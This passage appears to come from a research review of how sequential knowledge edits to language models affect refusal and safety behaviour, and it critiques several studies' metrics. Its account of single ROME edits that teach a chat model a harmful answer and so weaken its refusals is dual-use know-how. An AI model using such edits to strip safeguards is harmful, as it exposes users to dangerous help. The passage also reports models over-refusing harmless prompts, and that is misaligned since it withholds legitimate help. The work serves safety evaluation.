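Method papers tend to reuse tests from earlier papers. WISE takes its biography data from the GRACE experiments and its ZsRE split from MEND. MEMOIR follows WISE's evaluation settings and copies many of the scores for older methods from the WISE paper. This saves a lot of computing and makes the results easier to compare. Adding a new test takes more computing, because the team has to run every rival method again.

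Many of the models also had little safety behavior to lose, so counting their refusals wouldn't show much. WISE used the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which lacks the training that teaches the chat version to refuse. The Temporal test needs a model that hasn't seen recent events, so both teams used GPT-J, whose training text ends in 2020. A lack of safety behavior doesn't explain the gap in MEMOIR's tests, though, because Meta had trained their main model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests.

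The datasets mostly contain questions with short, fixed answers, which a program can score by matching tokens. A refusal can take many forms, so a human or another language model may need to judge it. But a first test wouldn't need a new kind of score. Researchers could take a few hundred harmful requests that the original model refuses and use them as unrelated prompts in the usual locality test, alongside the trivia questions. Not every changed answer would be harmful, but the test would show which answers someone needs to read.

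## What safety tests of edited models have found

Few researchers have measured how a long run of ordinary factual edits affects a model's refusals. In the longest such test, LLaMA3-8B could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after 5,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but not after 6,000. The model was also breaking down on other tasks at that point, so the result doesn't show whether editing can make a model less safe while it still works. Other studies used tests that don't involve refusal, or used edits that inserted harmful answers instead of ordinary facts.

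### XSTest after up to 10,000 edits

XSTest measures whether a model refuses requests for help with real harm and answers harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Refusing the harmless prompts is called over-refusal.

Suresh and Hariharan ran XSTest on four models after every 1,000 edits. They checked whether each model answered or refused when it should have, and reported the result as a single F1 score.

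| Model | Unedited | 1,000 edits | 3,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GPT-J | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

These are not refusal rates, which the paper doesn't report. It also doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether a reply was a refusal, which matters a lot once a model starts writing nonsense.

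As in the ability tests, a model that treats every prompt alike scores 0.33 if half the prompts are harmful. It gets this score whether it refuses everything or answers everything, although only in the second case does it comply with harmful requests. Higher scores are ambiguous too. With 100 prompts of each kind, a model scores 0.70 if it refuses all the harmful prompts and 55 of the harmless ones, or if it answers all the harmless prompts and 55 of the harmful ones.

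Suresh and Hariharan conclude that large-scale editing degrades refusal behavior. They also suggest that refusal may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is, because all four models end with a similar score. But if 0.33 is the score for a constant response, the models end there because none of them responds differently to the two kinds of prompt any longer. Three of them had little refusal behavior to begin with. GPT-J and GPT2-XL have no safety training, and Llama3.2-3B's starting score suggests that it was a base version without any either.

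Only LLaMA3-8B started with a safety score well above 0.33, and its score fell to that level between 5,000 and 6,000 edits. Its BoolQ score collapsed over the same interval, so a general breakdown of the model explains both drops more simply than a specific loss of refusals.

LLaMA3-8B's XSTest score had an earlier, smaller drop, from 0.84 to 0.70 by 3,000 edits, which means the model got nearly twice as many prompts wrong. Its MMLU score had hardly changed. This could be the most important kind of damage, in which a model still works but has become worse at deciding what to refuse. But the XSTest score was back at 0.84 after 5,000 edits, even though MMLU had fallen by then. The drop may be noise, or the edits may have temporarily made the model more cautious or more compliant. Separate scores for safe and unsafe prompts would show which way it moved.

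### TruthfulQA and ToxiGen in the older study

Li and colleagues, whose 2024 study supplied the older MMLU and GSM8K scores, made the stronger claim that even a few dozen edits compromise a model's safety. They evaluated models after up to 1,000 edits, using two tests that do not measure refusal: ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and TruthfulQA.

The TruthfulQA scores don't support the claim. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.302 before editing, 0.250 after 50 edits with ROME and 0.297 after 100. The score after 100 edits was close to the original even though the model could no longer answer exam questions, with an MMLU score near zero. If TruthfulQA scores don't distinguish a working model from a broken one, the five-point drop at 50 edits is weak evidence about safety.

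On ToxiGen, the scores 0.4333 and 0.5667 recur, and they add up to 1. One would expect this if the task had two classes, one containing 56.67% of the statements, and a broken model gave every statement the same label. Switching from one label to the other would then look like a 13-point change in safety. Some PMET rows also repeat ROME's, a fault similar to the one in the study's GRACE scores.

### Single edits that contain harmful answers

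The best-known evidence that editing can weaken refusals comes from a different kind of edit. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) used ROME to teach Llama-2-7b-chat the answer to one harmful question, then asked it other harmful questions, some on the same topic as the edit and some on different topics. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was unethical.

The questions came from three sets. The team built its own set, NicheHazardQA, by having Mistral-7B write questions on sensitive topics such as hate speech, propaganda and weapons, and keeping those that a safer model objected to. Mistral also wrote the answers used for the edits. HarmfulQA covers broader subjects such as history and business. DangerousQA mixes its topics, so it has no cross-topic test. The table shows the percentage of unethical replies before and after one edit, averaged over the topics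 in each set.

| Question set | Same topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| NicheHazardQA, 6 topics | 28.5 → 58.7 | 31.4 → 33.8 |
| HarmfulQA, 10 topics | 21.7 → 24.8 | 21.9 → 22.2 |
| DangerousQA | 3.7 → 7.9 | not tested |

On NicheHazardQA, a single edit doubled the rate of unethical replies on the same topic but had little effect on other topics. Collapse can't explain the increase, because MMLU accuracy stayed near 46.8% in the edited models checked.

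ROME's use of the subject's last token probably explains much of this pattern. For one example question, the team chose "hate speech and discrimination" as the subject. Other questions on that topic end with the same phrase, so they would retrieve the edited value directly. The edit would then be generalizing to related prompts, as edits are meant to, but with a harmful answer.

The effect was weaker in other setups. With MEMIT instead of ROME, the average rate of unethical replies on NicheHazardQA rose from 28.0% to 35.0%. With ROME on Mistral-7B, it rose only from 30.0% to 32.8%, and on the propaganda topic the rate fell by half. The measurements are noisy for single topics. On conspiracy theories, the unedited Llama model gave unethical replies 19.5% of the time in the ROME comparison and 33.3% in the MEMIT comparison. ROME's average rise of 30 points is too large to dismiss as noise,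 but some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Hazra and colleagues also emphasize how many replies turned from ethical to unethical, but that count can mislead because it leaves out replies that changed in the other direction. After the edit on conspiracy theories, 12.7% of the replies on other topics became unethical and 14.0% became ethical, so the overall rate of unethical replies fell slightly.

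These results don't show how thousands of ordinary factual edits, such as updates about athletes and prime ministers, would affect a model's safety. The team made at most four edits to a model, and each one trained it to comply with a harmful request, which an ordinary factual edit doesn't do. It is mildly reassuring that even these harmful edits had little effect on other topics, but small shifts could add up over thousands of edits. Some researchers reported in 2026 that sequential edits with methods of the ROME and MEMIT family can create safety risks even when the edited facts are harmless.

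### Damage to judgment when MMLU is unchanged

There is better evidence, though not about refusal, that ordinary edits can harm a model's judgment before its exam scores fall. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) examines whether an edited model can still judge when to trust a document that contradicts its memory. This matters for safety because a retrieved document may be out of date or written to mislead.

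Anand put 1,000 CounterFact edits into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts that no edit had touched. For each question q and passage c, he compared the remembered answer with a rival answer:

M = log P(rival | q, c) − log P(remembered | q, c)

A positive M means the model favors the rival answer. If that answer comes from the passage and is wrong, the model has adopted an error from the passage. The size of M shows the model's confidence, so a careful system could act only on its most confident decisions. Anand measured how well this works by averaging the error rate as the system accepts decisions in order from most to least confident, with a lower average being better.

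After 1,000 edits, this average error rose by 0.107 with a gently tuned version of LoRA and by 0.102 with MEMIT. Random weight changes as large as LoRA's raised it by only 0.005. Much larger random changes, which cut the MMLU score from 62.8% to 37.3%, raised it by 0.088, still less than either editor did. So the harm seems to come from something more specific than general damage to the model.

The LoRA model's MMLU score was exactly the same before and after the edits. However, all the published MMLU scores are multiples of 1/400, so the test probably had only 400 questions, too few to detect a loss of a point or two. The model's perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0, so the edits did other damage. In a separate test with real retrieval, where every question came with one correct document and two misleading ones, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT.

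The LoRA model had become harder to sway and the MEMIT model easier to sway, yet their average error rose by about the same amount. Similarly, an edited model might refuse as many requests as before but refuse the wrong ones, and its overall refusal rate would not show the problem.

AlphaEdit did much worse in this study. After 1,000 edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 27.5% on MMLU, close to guessing, although edit success was still 100%. Anand estimated the statistics on old knowledge from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection of that knowledge.

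### Why a collapsed model can look safe

If editing damages a model so badly that it writes only nonsense, it looks perfectly safe on a test that counts harmful answers, because it can't explain how to make a weapon, for example. The same model looks completely unsafe on a test that counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that", because nonsense doesn't contain them.

Suppose an unedited model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and helps with 5. After thousands of edits, it refuses 48, helps with 12 and replies to the other 40 with nonsense. The drop in refusals from 95% to 48% exaggerates the danger, since most of the lost refusals have become nonsense. The rate of harmful answers has risen from 5% to 12% of all replies, or 20% of the 60 replies that make sense. After a few thousand more edits, every reply might be nonsense, and the rate of harmful answers would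 fall to zero. A researcher who tested only the final model would miss the earlier rise in harmful answers.

This problem makes it hard to interpret LLaMA3-8B's drop on XSTest. If the edited model wrote nonsense and the scoring counted anything other than a refusal as an answer, the model would score 0.33 without giving any harmful help. The fluency scores don't show whether this happened. In Suresh and Hariharan's CounterFact runs, LLaMA3-8B's fluency fell from 569 before editing to 324 after 5,000 edits, while its XSTest score was as high as before editing. After 10,000 edits, fluency had recovered to 534, but the XSTest score was 0.33. Either the two tests used models in different states, or at least one of these measures is unreliable.

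A model can also look safe because it refuses too much, and a test with only harmful prompts won't reveal this. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studies fine-tuned rather than edited models, and it measures refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless XSTest prompts separately. When the researchers trained models first to refuse harmful requests and then to decline questions they couldn't answer, the Llama model refused 74.8% of the harmless prompts and the Gemma model refused 84.2%.

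### What an adequate test would need

Researchers should start the test with an instruction-tuned model that refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. They should edit in thousands of ordinary facts and state the batch size. They should also check with free generation that the model learned the facts, since an editor that changes nothing will preserve every refusal. They should write prompts in the model's normal chat format, because a model may refuse less often without it.

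Researchers should then judge whether each reply makes sense and, if it does, whether the model refused or helped. They should report the shares of refusals, helpful answers and nonsense separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, would help show whether nonsense is limited to sensitive topics. Some of the harmful prompts should mention edited subjects, since codebooks and side memories are most likely to activate on those.

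A few hundred prompts of each kind would be enough to detect a large change. With 200 harmful prompts and a refusal rate of 95%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. It would also help to record which prompts the model stopped refusing and which it started refusing, because these changes can cancel out in the overall refusal rate.

Researchers should run the same safety prompts at many points along the edit sequence. LLaMA3-8B went from its best XSTest score to its worst within 1,000 edits, so even Suresh and Hariharan's intervals were too wide to show what happened in between. Researchers should also run tests of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K, at the same points. If refusals weaken while ability holds steady, editing has damaged safety in particular, rather than breaking the model so that everything fails at once.

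Anand's experiment provides a good pattern for the comparison runs:

- **No edits.** Running the prompts twice on the unedited model shows how many replies change by chance.
- **Random changes of the same size.** Adding noise to the same layers shows what any disturbance of that size would do. Several larger amounts of noise show how refusals decline as a model loses general ability.
- **Fine-tuning on the same facts.** An operator who decided against editing might well do this instead. If refusals weaken equally in both cases, the cause may be training on thousands of short factual answers, not the editing method.
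- **Shuffled answers.** Giving each fact another fact's answer keeps the procedure the same but removes the sense of the edits. In Anand's tests, this reproduced nearly all the damage from an aggressively tuned LoRA after 100 edits, so he treated that damage as an artifact of the fine-tuning.

Repeating the edits in different orders is also important, because a single run can give a poor idea of the size of the effect. When Anand made the same 1,000 edits to Mistral-7B-Instruct with the gentle LoRA in three orders, the increase in average error ranged from 0.047 to 0.149.

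None of this needs much computing by the field's standards. At the speed Fang and colleagues measured, 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to LLaMA3-8B take about six hours. Testing 400 prompts before editing and after every 500 edits would produce 8,400 short replies, few enough for a language model to judge, with people checking a sample.
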